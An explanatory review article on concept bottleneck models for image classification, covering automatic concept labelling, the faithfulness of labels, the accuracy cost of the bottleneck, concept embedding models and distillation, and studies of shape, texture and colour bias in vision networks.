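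De Santis and colleagues tune the label predictor so that, averaged over all images and classes, it takes five concepts to cover 95 per cent of the total contribution to a class's score. A concept's contribution is its own score times its weight, ignoring the sign. *Improving AI models' ability to explain their predictions*, from MIT News, overstates the limit when it reports that the method uses only five concepts for each prediction. For the shrike, "black mask across eyes" added 4.64 to the score, the grey body with white underparts 1.75, the white wingbars 1.60, the dark cap 0.30 and the light grey body with black wings 0.23. The other 273 concepts together added nothing, so the first four account for about 97 per cent of the total. Another photograph may need more than five, and 271 of the 278 concepts have some weight for at least one species.

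At this setting, the model correctly identified 73.7 per cent of the birds, 72.8 per cent of the skin lesions and 72.2 per cent of the ImageNet images, compared with 76.7, 79.4 and 76.2 per cent for the network it came from. Label-free CBMs limited to the same average of five concepts scored 58.1, 61.4 and 62.2 per cent. Much of the gain depends on the quality of the language model. With an open-source model in place of GPT-4.1, accuracy on ImageNet fell to 56.8 per cent, partly because its names were more generic and so many merged that only 1,768 of the 2,648 concepts remained.

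Even 278 concepts are a lot to inspect. *AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) searches for the smallest set of hidden units that a task needs. It uses an unrestricted classifier as the teacher and adds one concept to the bottleneck per round. In each round, a program finds the images on which the current concepts explain the teacher's outputs worst, then finds the regions of those images that affect the teacher's output but not yet the bottleneck's. It then adds the hidden unit active in those regions that best accounts for the remaining difference between the two outputs. In a ten-class task, round 11 added a unit for toothed chains, which helped with chainsaws, and round 15 added one for small spheres, which helped with golf balls.

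The final label predictor then learns from the true answers. Training repeatedly cuts the concept list off at a random point, so the predictor can later answer from the first few concepts and use more only when its confidence is low. It needed two concepts to pass 90 per cent confidence on a picture of a gorilla, but 14 to reach 95 per cent on a picture of a polar bear. Across six image datasets, the method selected 145 concepts on average and came within half a percentage point of the teacher's accuracy. The skin lesion task needed far more concepts than most of the others.

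Stammer and colleagues name the concepts last. Because the list is short, they can use an automated agent that generates or edits pictures to test, for example, whether a unit responds to colour or shape. They still want a person to check the names.

### Are the automatic labels right?

A model's accuracy on the task is poor evidence that its concept labels are right. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) trained some CBMs on 100 ImageNet classes using random strings of letters as concepts, and others using terms from Roman law. Both kinds were more than 85 per cent accurate. In these models the concept encoder adds only a linear layer to the trained network, and the label predictor is also linear. Two linear functions in a row are equivalent to one, so with enough concepts the model can reproduce an ordinary classifier whatever the concepts are called.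 Tapli and colleagues recommend adding a non-linear step to the concept encoder and testing the concept list before training to see whether each image activates a few concepts strongly or many weakly.

Checking the labels requires images whose true concepts are known. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) used computer-drawn objects that vary in shape, colour and texture, such as a red striped square. A label-free CBM trained on CLIP's labels identified 99 per cent of the objects correctly, but only 56 per cent of its concept predictions were right, little better than chance. When they replaced its label predictor with the correct rule from concepts to objects, object accuracy fell to 54 per cent, because the original predictor had learned to get the right answer from wrong concepts.

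Wrong labels do not always have this effect. When Schmalwasser and colleagues flipped a quarter of the true labels at random, the concept predictions were still 98 per cent accurate. Nothing in the image predicts a random mistake, so the concept layer cannot learn it, and the mistakes average out. But if a labeller marks "boat" wherever there is water, the water predicts the mistake and the concept layer learns to detect water. For label errors to average out in a linear concept layer, they must be uncorrelated with the network's activations. All three labelling models that Schmalwasser and colleagues tested, including CLIP, made errors that were correlated with the activations. The test images were drawn shapes on a white background, unlike the photographs these models learned from, so the test was probably harder for them than most real tasks.

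Using example images from another dataset carries a similar risk. A post-hoc CBM that learned its concepts from abstract patterns recognised them with 98 per cent accuracy in such patterns and 77 per cent accuracy in the drawn objects. It identified all of the objects with its own label predictor, but only 21 per cent when the correct rule replaced that predictor.

Labels for real photographs can only be checked against human labels, which also contain errors. De Santis and colleagues found that GPT-4.1's labels for 293 bird attributes agreed with the human ones 69 per cent of the time. Showing the model one picture at a time instead of 25 raised agreement to 74 per cent, but doing this for ImageNet would have raised the cost from $370 to $9,250.

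In *Clarity*, Panousis and Marcos (2026) measured how often the concepts behind a prediction are present in the picture. They used the bird photographs with all 312 attributes and SUN, a collection of scenes with 102 attributes. One group of models got its concept scores from a layer trained on the human labels, and the other from CLIP's comparison of each picture with each attribute's name. In both groups, a learned mask switched off most of the concepts for each picture.

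Panousis and Marcos record three numbers between 0 and 1. Accuracy *A* is the share of correct answers, sparsity *S* is the share of concepts switched off, and precision *P* is the share of the remaining concepts that the human labels confirm. They combine the three in a harmonic mean:

Clarity = 3 / (1/A + 1/S + 1/P).

A harmonic mean stays low if any one of its parts is low, so a model can't make up for wrong concepts with high accuracy. Two of their bird models show why this matters:

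| Source of concept scores | Accuracy | Sparsity | Precision | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Layer trained on human labels | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.72 |

The two are almost the same in accuracy and sparsity. But the CLIP model uses about 14 attributes for a typical bird, and only two or three of them are correct. The mask learns only from whether the species is right, so nothing in its training favours true attributes. If CLIP's score for "red bill" is high for one species of blackbird, that score helps to identify the species whatever colour the bill is. CLIP's scores for the bird attributes were close to random, though they were better for the scenes.

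Panousis and Marcos also tested the older methods using the bird attributes as concepts. Precision was 11 per cent for a post-hoc CBM and 17 per cent for a label-free one. Their two example birds have 28 and 30 of the 312 attributes, so for those birds a random choice would be right about one time in ten. Panousis and Marcos acknowledge that these methods were designed for much larger lists of concepts. Precision also favours models trained on human labels, because it is measured against the same kind of labels. Measuring it requires human labels for every concept, which generated and extracted lists do not have.

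In a separate test, 50 people saw the concepts behind a prediction and judged whether the prediction was correct. Their average confidence in a model had a correlation of 0.97 with its Clarity, but the correlation with precision alone was nearly as high, at 0.94.

### Whose concepts are they?

Extracting concepts from the network changes the purpose of a CBM. The radiologist in the 2020 paper wanted to ask about the joint space in her own terms. A list of concepts taken from the network may not include the joint space, and she would have to learn the network's terms before she could ask anything. De Santis and colleagues see this as an opportunity because modern systems often match or exceed human experts. They cite researchers who extracted concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters. That is a good reason to study a network's concepts, but studying them is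 a different aim from making a network use ours. Learning from a network's concepts also assumes that people can tell what those concepts are.

The names are a weak point. In the skin-lesion model, the largest contribution to one diagnosis of melanoma came from "atypical irregular dark brown to black blotches with asymmetric borders and variegated pigmentation". This name combines several properties, so a doctor who wanted to correct the score would not know what to enter for a dark blotch with even borders. The same explanation listed a "blue-white veil", a term dermatologists use. The network may have found the sign they mean by it, or GPT-4.1 may have applied the textbook term to something that looked similar.

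Andreas Hotho, a data scientist at the University of Würzburg who was not involved in the work of De Santis and colleagues, told MIT News that bottlenecks derived from a model's own mechanisms could give explanations more faithful to the model. In their method, however, the new concept layer learns from GPT-4.1's labels, which seem to depend more on the wording of a concept's description than on what the network detected. When the researchers replaced five of the 25 reference pictures with pictures of a different attribute, GPT-4.1 was hardly more likely to label that attribute as the concept. So if a description misses what the hidden unit detected, the finished model learns the concept described instead.

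The objection that people must learn the machine's concepts applies more fully to AnyBottle, where the hidden units form the bottleneck. A wrong name there misleads the reader but does not change the computation. Even a correctly named concept can be a bad reason for a prediction. Stammer and colleagues note that their method selects concepts because they agree with the teacher, so if the teacher relies on a shortcut, the bottleneck will reproduce it.

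But an extracted list can also reveal a shortcut that an expert's list would have hidden. De Santis and colleagues show a wedding photograph that their ImageNet model correctly labels "bridegroom". The concept "bride in white wedding dress holding bouquet" contributed most to that label, well ahead of the man's suit. An expert describing a bridegroom would probably not begin with the bride. A developer who reads this explanation knows to test the model on pictures of grooms standing alone.

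## How much accuracy does the restriction cost?

Because a CBM makes the same prediction for all images with the same concept scores, the choice of concepts sets a minimum loss that better training cannot remove. Errors by the concept encoder and the label predictor add to this minimum.

### The least possible loss

Information theory gives the minimum in terms of log loss, another name for cross-entropy. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, so a model that gives the correct answer a probability of one half loses one bit. Let X be the image, Y the answer and C the concept values, which the encoder computes from the image. Averaged over all images, the best possible CBM loses more than the best possible unrestricted network by

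H(Y|C) − H(Y|X) = I(X;Y|C).

H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about the answer that remains after making perfect use of the image. No model can have a lower average log loss. It is above zero if some images leave the answer open, such as a blurred photograph that could show either of two sparrow species. H(Y|C) is the uncertainty that remains after making perfect use of the concept values alone. It cannot be smaller than H(Y|X), because anyone with the image could also compute the concept values. The difference is the conditional mutual information, I(X;Y|C), which measures how much the image would still reveal about the answer to someone who already knew the concept values.

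Suppose a CBM must distinguish 200 equally common bird species using three yes-or-no concepts. Three concepts allow 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 descriptions, and the label predictor gives one answer for each, so it can name at most 8 species and its accuracy cannot exceed 4 per cent. Identifying one species among 200 takes log₂ 200 = 7.64 bits, and the description supplies at most 3. That leaves at least 4.64 bits of uncertainty, as much as in a choice among 25 equally likely species. If the photographs leave no doubt about the species, H(Y|X) is zero and the restriction loses at least 4.64 bits of information.

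Eight concepts would allow 256 descriptions, enough for every species to have its own, if someone could find eight properties that divide the birds that evenly. The 4 per cent ceiling also assumes hard values of 0 or 1. Three graded scores can take thousands of values, so a model could encode the species in their decimals and exceed the ceiling through leakage.

The restriction doesn't reduce accuracy if, once the concepts are known, the image gives no further information about the answer. Such concepts are complete for the task, even if they leave out most of what the picture shows. If a car must stop for a pedestrian or a red light, those two concepts are complete for the decision to stop, and the colour of the pedestrian's coat doesn't matter. Completeness depends on the task as well as the concepts. Red, round and striped are enough to tell a beach ball from a tomato, but not from a striped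 Christmas bauble.

Even with complete concepts, a CBM can lose accuracy if its label predictor is too simple. *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) includes a test in which the answer is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present. The concepts determine the answer, but a linear label predictor can't compute it. Any weights that give "yes" for each concept alone, and "no" for neither, also give "yes" for both.

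A bottleneck can also improve accuracy, because real networks learn from a limited number of examples and never reach the theoretical minimum. Koh and colleagues analysed a simple case in which each of *k* concepts is a weighted sum of *d* input numbers plus noise, and the answer is a weighted sum of the concepts plus noise. They compared an independently trained bottleneck with a model that predicts the answer directly from the input. For each they took the excess error, the part that a perfect model would avoid. With a large number of training examples,

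excess error with bottleneck / excess error without ≤ ((k/d)·σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²),

where σ_Y² is the variance of the noise in the answer and σ_C² that of the noise in the concepts. With 1,000 input numbers, ten concepts, an answer noise of 1 and a concept noise of 0.1, the ratio is at most 0.11 / 1.1, or one tenth. The advantage shrinks as the concept labels get noisier or the list gets longer.

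### Birds and knees in 2020

In Koh and colleagues' 2020 experiments, the bottleneck reduced accuracy on one task and improved it on another. The table gives the share of birds assigned to the wrong species and, for the knees, the root-mean-square error on a severity scale from 0 to 3.

| Model | Birds | Knees |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted network | 17.5% | 0.441 |
| CBM, joint training | 19.9% | 0.418 |
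| CBM, sequential training | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| CBM, independent training | 24.0% | 0.435 |
| Concepts predicted alongside the answer | 16.2% | 0.425 |

Radiologists use the ten knee concepts when they grade arthritis, so the list is probably close to complete. The concept labels also let the sequential model, trained on about a quarter of the x-rays, do as well as the unrestricted network trained on all of them.

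On the bird dataset, every CBM was less accurate than the unrestricted network, by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. Jointly trained CBMs lost the least accuracy, but some of their advantage may come from leakage.

Two of Koh and colleagues' comparisons help show where the loss of accuracy comes from. Their unrestricted network also had a layer of 112 units, but these were not assigned to named concepts. Removing that layer changed the error only from 17.5 to 17.3 per cent, so the narrow layer itself did little or no harm. In the last row of the table, a network that learned to predict the concepts alongside the species, without having to use them, had the lowest error of all. The concept labels were therefore useful as extra training material, and the loss came from making the network decide by the concepts alone.

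### Larger collections of images

Encoders have improved a great deal since 2020, and CBMs have improved with them. In March 2026, Tapli and colleagues reported 86.7 per cent accuracy for a CBM on the same birds, higher than the unrestricted network of 2020. To measure how much the restriction lowers accuracy today, one has to compare restricted and unrestricted models with the same encoder.

Tapli and colleagues made that comparison on 100 classes from ImageNet and on Places365, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of place. Both models used embeddings of the images from the same fixed encoder, ResNet-50. The unrestricted model classified each embedding directly with a linear classifier. The CBM first used a non-linear layer to turn the embedding into scores for concepts that GPT-3 had listed, and then classified the image from those scores. With the CBM, accuracy fell from 91.3 to 82.3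 per cent on the ImageNet classes and from 47.3 to 33.6 per cent on Places365, a loss of more than a quarter of the correct answers on Places365.

They also varied the encoder and the vision-language model, which scores each concept against each training image. The next table gives accuracy on the 100 ImageNet classes for their complete method, which adds a training step called distillation, explained below.

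| Image encoder | Unrestricted | CBM, least accurate labelling model | CBM, most accurate labelling model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91.3% | 85.6% | 90.1% |
| DINOv2 | 92.7% | 89.3% | 92.2% |
| Franca | 94.1% | 88.4% | 93.7% |
| Perception Encoder | 96.6% | 93.6% | 96.1% |

With the right pair of models, the loss in accuracy falls to about half a percentage point. The concept names are the same throughout, so the difference between the last two columns must come from the scores, not from a more complete list. The scores in the last column may be more accurate, or they may carry more information beyond what the names describe.

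The choice of concepts does affect these models. When Tapli and colleagues replaced the concept names with random strings, accuracy on the ImageNet classes dropped by about 25 points. Accuracy was still well over 50 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for guessing, so the drop does not settle how much of a CBM's accuracy comes from its concepts.

On the full ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, their best CBM reached 81.6 per cent. The label-free CBM of 2023 had reached 72.0 per cent, but with an older encoder. De Santis and colleagues limited their models to about five concepts per prediction, and the models lost 3 to 7 points on their three tasks.

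### Pain in sheep

On a small dataset, it can be hard to tell whether the restriction lowers accuracy at all. *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?* (Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán, September 2026) reports results on 484 photographs of sheep's faces, of which 334 show no pain, 126 moderate pain and 24 severe pain. Its CBM scores eight states of the ears, eyes and nose from a clinical pain scale, such as "ear rotated" and "eye partly closed", and a linear function turns the eight scores into a pain level.

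A model that always answered "no pain" would be right for 69 per cent of the photographs. Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán therefore used Cohen's κ, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A model that always gives the same answer gets a κ of 0, and perfect agreement gets 1. The CBM scored 0.524, and a network with no concepts scored 0.609. A third network, which compared each part of the face with the clinical descriptions but also had direct access to that part's appearance, scored 0.578. The CBM therefore scored 0.05 to 0.09 lower than the other two. But the results varied by 0.05 to 0.08 between the five ways of splitting the data, and Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán do not claim that any single difference is significant.

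The third network's explanations did not show how it produced its output. It appeared to use the clinical descriptions, but removing one of them changed the output by about one part in ten thousand.

The CBM named the right state for 80.1 per cent of the annotated parts, while a program that always named the most common state for each part would score 86.9 per cent. Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán explain that the CBM trades a little accuracy on common states for the ability to find the rare ones that indicate pain. It recognised 52.5 per cent of rotated ears and 58.7 per cent of partly closed eyes, and the simpler program would miss all of them.

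Their counts for each state suggest a different reason for the low total. The CBM did learn something about ears and eyes, since it was right about 91 per cent of the time on the two together, against 86 per cent for the constant program. The whole shortfall comes from the nose, about which it learned hardly anything. It recognised only 24.3 per cent of the noses with the most common shape.

Training the same bottleneck without concept labels left κ unchanged, while concept accuracy fell to 10.9 per cent. The loss here therefore seems to come from reducing a face to eight numbers, whether or not they are trained to match named concepts. On the bird task, a bottleneck without concept labels had not reduced accuracy.

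### Side channels

The simplest way to recover accuracy is to give the label predictor extra information Z from the image along with the concepts. The least possible loss is then I(X;Y|C,Z), which is zero when Z contains whatever the concepts leave out. In the post-hoc CBM, for example, such a side channel recovered most of the lost accuracy.

When unlabelled units are added to the concept layer of a CBM, the named concepts no longer account for the whole decision, and correcting them has less effect. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that CBMs with such units matched unrestricted networks in accuracy, but replacing their predicted concepts with the true values did little to improve their answers. If the unlabelled units already identify the species, the named scores add little to the prediction.

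Koh and colleagues foresaw this difficulty and suggested penalising the side channel, or training it so that it cannot carry information about the named concepts. The side channel would then supply only information missing from the concept list.

### Concept embedding models

A concept embedding model (CEM) attaches the extra information to the concepts themselves. Each concept *i* gets two vectors, both computed from the image. One, c⁺ᵢ, stands for "present" and the other, c⁻ᵢ, for "absent". A scoring function reads both and estimates the probability pᵢ that the concept is present. The label predictor then receives the mixture

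cᵢ = pᵢ·c⁺ᵢ + (1 − pᵢ)·c⁻ᵢ.

Suppose that, for one photograph, the "present" vector for red is (2, 1), the "absent" vector is (−1, 0), and the probability of red is 0.1. The mixture is 0.1 × (2, 1) + 0.9 × (−1, 0) = (−0.7, 0.1). If a person sees that the object is red and sets the probability to 1, the label predictor receives (2, 1) instead. Training a CEM includes random corrections to about a quarter of the concepts, which prepare the label predictor for this change. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used vectors of 16 numbers for images, so the 112 bird concepts take up 1,792 numbers instead of 112.

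The two vectors differ from image to image. For another red object the "present" vector might be (1, 3), so a beach ball and a bauble with identical concept probabilities can still get different answers. The minimum loss for the named concepts therefore doesn't apply to a CEM.

This helps most when the list is incomplete. In one experiment, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues sorted photographs of faces into 256 classes, one for each combination of eight yes-or-no attributes, but supplied only six of the attributes as concepts. Each combination of the six therefore fits four classes, and only information outside the named concepts can separate them. The CEM was about five points more accurate than an unrestricted network. The concept labels probably helped as extra training data, as they did with the birds in 2020.

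The vectors in a CEM can carry information beyond the concepts they represent. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues argue that all the information still flows through concepts, because training supervises the entire vector, but that supervision only requires that the concept's probability can be computed from the two vectors. The vectors for "has white wings" were close together for birds of the same species, so they also held information about the species. When the researchers deliberately entered a few wrong concept values, the CEM lost less accuracy than ordinary CBMs. They suggest that even the wrong vector carries information useful for the task. This makes the model less sensitive to a user's mistakes, but it also means that the answer depends on more than the concept values a user can see.

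### Distillation

Tapli and colleagues try to recover accuracy without adding a path around the concepts. They use knowledge distillation, in which one model learns to imitate the outputs of another, called the teacher. Here the teacher is the unrestricted linear classifier. For a photograph of a beach ball, it might assign 70 per cent to "beach ball" and 25 per cent to "bauble", which gives more information than the correct label alone. The label predictor learns from the correct labels as usual, with an added penalty for differing from the teacher's probabilities.

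With ResNet-50, distillation raised the CBM's accuracy from 82.3 to 85.5 per cent on the ImageNet classes, closing about a third of the gap, and from 33.6 to 35.4 per cent on Places365, closing about an eighth. The concept scores are the same with and without the teacher, so distillation can only help the label predictor use them better; it cannot reduce the lowest possible loss.

Distillation loosens the restriction less than a side channel does, because the label predictor still receives only concept scores. However, the label predictor learns to imitate a teacher model that does not use concepts. If the scores contain information beyond the concepts they are named after, training on the teacher's outputs may help the label predictor exploit it. Tapli and colleagues say that distilled CBMs still need to be checked for such leakage.

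### More than one label predictor

De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts*, replace the single label predictor with several, called experts, and add a network that chooses among them based on the image. (This is Francesco De Santis of Turin, not Antonio De Santis of Milan, who extracts concept lists from trained networks.) In the simplest version, each expert is a linear function. They tested it on photographs of 50 kinds of animal and on the birds, first with the full concept list and then with most concepts removed. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

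| Model | Animals, 85 concepts | Animals, 9 concepts | Birds, 112 concepts | Birds, 22 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One linear function | 97.6 | 74.2 | 68.6 | 54.6 |
| One small neural network | 97.5 | 74.5 | 70.4 | 56.1 |
| Two linear functions and a selector | 97.6 | 97.3 | 70.0 | 68.4 |
| CEM | 97.6 | 97.4 | 81.8 | 77.7 |
| Unrestricted network | 97.6 | 97.6 | 81.7 | 81.3 |

The restriction doesn't reduce accuracy on the animals when the model uses all 85 concepts, but accuracy falls by 23 points when it uses only nine, including "stripes", "flippers" and "fierce". Replacing the linear function with a neural network barely helps, which suggests that the concepts lack the necessary information.

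A second linear function nevertheless recovers almost all of the lost accuracy. Both functions receive the same nine scores, so the improvement must come from the selector, which has access to the image. If the selector uses only one function for each image, its choice adds up to one bit of information, as a tenth yes-or-no concept would. That could be enough to separate two animals with the same nine attributes. However, this extra concept has no name, and Francesco De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that the selector is a black box. A user can read both functions in full but can't tell why the model used one rather than the other.

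Accuracy on the bird dataset drops for a different reason. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues describe the 112 attributes as complete for identifying the species, yet a label predictor made of one linear function is 13 points less accurate than the unrestricted network. The attributes are complete when their true values are known, but the label predictor receives only estimates. In this experiment the linear models got about 95 per cent of the concepts right, which leaves about five wrong values for a typical photograph.

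Some kinds of label predictor tolerate such errors much better than others. Francesco De Santis and colleagues also tested an older model whose rules require every concept in a list to have the right value. A single wrong score makes a rule fail, and with 112 concepts the model identified fewer than 1 per cent of the birds.

When the concepts are sufficient but a weighted sum of them isn't, an expert can use another kind of formula. For pictures of a pendulum, the quantity to predict was 8·sin(θ) + 10, where θ is the angle. A linear function was off by 3.04 on average. Francesco De Santis and colleagues then used a search program to build a formula from operations such as multiplication and sine. The program found the correct formula almost exactly, and the average error fell to about 0.33. An unrestricted network had a lower error, 0.14, but a person who understands sines can check the formula.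 This kind of improvement requires no information beyond the named concepts.

### Is there a trade-off?

Researchers disagree about whether such losses reflect a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin calls the idea of a necessary trade-off a myth in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). In *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), Rudin, Chen and colleagues write that there is no scientific evidence for a general trade-off.

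Their case is strongest for tabular data, where each input already means something, such as a patient's age or number of past strokes. Most methods reach similar accuracy on such data. One of their examples is COMPAS, a proprietary formula used in US courts to predict reoffending, which may need more than 130 inputs but seems to be no more accurate than a small decision tree that uses a couple of variables. They explain that many problems have a large number of different models that come close to the lowest possible error. The more such models there are, the more likely it is that one of them is simple enough to understand.

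*Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) states that there is a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability when none of the accurate models is interpretable. Whether that is the case depends on the data and on what one counts as interpretable.

Images are harder, because a single pixel means almost nothing. Rudin and colleagues accept that neural networks have the advantage there, but argue that interpretable neural networks can match uninterpretable ones. They cite the 2020 CBM paper, whose knee results fit this claim but whose bird results do not. They also cite concept whitening, but that method does not restrict the later layers to named concepts.

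They also define interpretability more broadly than the CBM literature does. A model counts as interpretable if it obeys field-specific constraints that make it easier to understand. A network that explains its answer by showing similar parts of training images qualifies, even if nobody has named what those parts have in common. They acknowledge that very small models almost always lose accuracy, and a limit of five concepts per prediction restricts a model in the same way.

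Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues agree that ordinary CBMs face a trade-off and present the CEM as a way to avoid it. They measure interpretability by grouping images with similar concept vectors and checking whether the images in each group have the same label for that concept. A vector can score well on this test while containing any amount of other information. In the bird dataset, every member of a species has the same concept labels, so a vector that only identified the species would also produce groups with matching labels. An unrestricted network trained without concept labels scored higher on average than the ordinary CBMs. The test measures whether a concept can be read from a vector, but not whether the answer depends only on the concept, which is the requirement that reduces accuracy.

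Antonio De Santis, whose models send every prediction through named concepts, told MIT News that "black-box models that are not interpretable still outperform ours". This is compatible with what Rudin and colleagues say about tables of patient records. But it counts against their claim that interpretable networks for images lose no accuracy, if "interpretable" means deciding by a short list of named concepts.

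*Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (2020) treats interpretability as a constraint on learning and shows that this constraint can lower accuracy, raise it or leave it unchanged. The constraint lowers accuracy when it rules out the best models, and it can raise accuracy when it rules out mistakes that a model would otherwise learn from the training data.

An experiment by Koh and colleagues illustrates the second effect. They pasted each bird onto a new background, using a different kind of background for each species in the training images, then reassigned the backgrounds for the test. The unrestricted network had learned to use the background and got 62.7 per cent of the species wrong. The CBMs got between 48.2 and 49.6 per cent wrong, because birds with the same wing colour had appeared against many different backgrounds. Koh and colleagues designed the test to be hard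 for networks that rely on the background, and they do not expect every concept list to give the same protection.

Rudin and colleagues support their broadest claim with a related argument that, in practice, developers who understand a model can find its faults and correct the data, which makes the finished system more accurate. Comparisons on a fixed set of test images leave out this benefit. For CBMs, the benefit would depend on whether the concepts in an explanation produced the answer.

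## What do learned representations contain that human concepts leave out?

Two networks can be equally accurate but rely on different evidence. One might recognise cats by their outline and the other by their fur, and a test on ordinary photographs, which show both, would not reveal the difference. Similarly, a CBM can match an unrestricted network's accuracy but lack something that network learned to use, because nobody put it on the concept list. To find out what might be missing, researchers have altered pictures so that only some of the evidence remains. In chess, they have also tested whether experts can learn unnamed ideas from a network.

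### A cat with elephant skin

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) used style transfer to repaint one image with the texture of another, producing pictures whose shape and texture conflict, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. People and four networks trained on ImageNet then sorted 1,280 of these pictures into 16 everyday categories. All four networks had recognised every source image correctly, so a network that answered "elephant" could recognise the cat in the original image.

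The resulting score, called shape bias, is the number of answers that match the shape divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture. People had a shape bias of 95.9 per cent. The networks' scores ranged from 17.2 per cent for VGG-16 to 42.9 per cent for AlexNet, with ResNet-50 at 22.1 per cent.

Texture alone is enough to classify much of ImageNet. Geirhos and colleagues tested a network that sees only patches of 9 × 9 pixels and so can't trace an outline. The right class was among its five best guesses for 70 per cent of the images, compared with 92.9 per cent for an ordinary ResNet-50. They also repainted every ImageNet image in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the class. The patch network's score was only 10 per cent when it was trained and tested on these images. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on them had a shape bias of 81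 per cent, so the preference for texture came largely from the training images rather than the network's design.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) question whether the experiment measured texture at all, because the borrowed textures also contain colours and pieces of outline, and cover the background as well as the object. People also answered by clicking on icons showing each category's silhouette, which may have nudged them towards shape.

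Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy was left. To destroy an object's overall shape, they cut the picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6 × 6 grid also breaks up the parts, such as an ear or a wheel. A smoothing filter removes fine texture but keeps most edges, and converting to greyscale removes colour. They tested 20 people and 12 networks. The table gives the percentage of original accuracy that remained.

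| Cue removed | People | ResNet-50, basic training | ResNet-50, modern training | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall shape | 96.5 | 83.2 | 94.3 | 95.9 |
| Local shape | 76.3 | 27.6 | 61.8 | 75.8 |
| Texture | 97.9 | 79.5 | 86.7 | 94.9 |
| Colour | 99.9 | 92.4 | 94.8 | 98.4 |

The basic ResNet-50 depended most on local shape, meaning contours within small regions. A concept list with only whole-object shapes and surface textures would leave this out. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that the measurement is imperfect, because smoothing leaves some texture behind and shuffling adds artificial edges between the pieces. They also found that networks for everyday photographs relied mainly on shape, while those for medical images relied more on colour and those for aerial and satellite images more on texture.

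Whether a recent network appears to prefer shape or texture depends on the test. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) object that shape bias is only a ratio, so a network that recognises 8 per cent of the shapes and 2 per cent of the textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80 and 20 per cent. Many of the original pictures were also hard to read. When 88 people tried to name the textures in them, their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.29. Kim and colleagues built a new test from 20 classes that people recognise easily by either shape or texture, and agreement on the textures rose to 0.80. ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.77 on the old test but 0.49 on the new one, which is effectively no preference. DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, both preferred shape.

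Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) reviewed results on the original test in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* and found that most networks still had a shape bias between 0.2 and 0.4. They trained a ResNet-50 on images that were at first blurred, faint and almost colourless, as a newborn sees, and that gradually improved to adult quality. Its shape bias reached 0.90. A network given a milder version of this training reached 0.70 and was slightly more accurate than one trained on sharp images throughout (65.0 against 63.0 per cent). *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) finds that standard image networks still mostly follow texture on a small set of pictures whose shape and texture conflict, while networks trained with the help of text shift markedly towards shape.

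### Three cues in three networks

Ge, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Contributions of Shape, Texture, and Color in Visual Recognition*, built a system that processes these three cues separately. A program cuts the object out of its background and makes three reduced versions of it. The shape version is a map of estimated depth within the object's outline. The texture version is four small greyscale patches from inside the object. The colour version is the picture scrambled so that the mix of colours remains but all form disappears. Three copies of ResNet-18 each learn to classify one of these versions. Their weights are then fixed, and a small network combines their output vectors into an answer.

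To measure how much shape contributes to a class *k*, Ge and colleagues compute

S = ReLU( Σⱼ αⱼVⱼ ), where αⱼ = ∂pₖ/∂Vⱼ.

The method calculates shape's contribution by multiplying each number Vⱼ in the shape vector by the rate at which the probability of the class, pₖ, changes with that number. It then adds up the products and sets a negative total to zero. It does the same for texture and colour, then expresses each contribution as a share of the three combined.

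Ge and colleagues chose three sets of ImageNet classes that they expected to depend mainly on shape, texture or colour. The expected cue contributed most in each set, at 47 per cent for shape, 65 per cent for texture and 70 per cent for colour. They also asked 109 people to identify objects from the reduced pictures. The next table shows the percentage of correct answers from each cue alone.

| Set of classes | Networks: shape | Networks: texture | Networks: colour | People: shape | People: texture | People: colour |
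|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape, 12 classes | 90 | 84 | 71 | 90.0 | 49.0 | 16.8 |
| Texture, 14 classes | 64 | 81 | 65 | 33.1 | 40.0 | 11.1 |
| Colour, 17 classes | 70 | 73 | 82 | 32.3 | 19.7 | 46.5 |

Ge and colleagues emphasise that people and networks both do best with the cue for which the set was chosen, but the differences between them are large. On the shape set, the colour network identified 71 per cent of the objects from a scrambled mix of colours, while people identified 17 per cent and guessing would give 8. The network found information in the colours that people could not use. Practice may explain some of the gap, because each network had about 800 training images per class and people saw two example pictures.

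This design restricts the kind of evidence a network can use, but does not require the network to encode that evidence as named concepts. The colour network passes on a vector whose entries need not mean "red" or "brown", and much of the information that gave it 71 per cent may not correspond to any colour word. A CBM would have to pass the same information through a short list of colour words. This restriction matters for the bird photographs, where Ge and colleagues found that colour contributed most, probably because the species have similar shapes.

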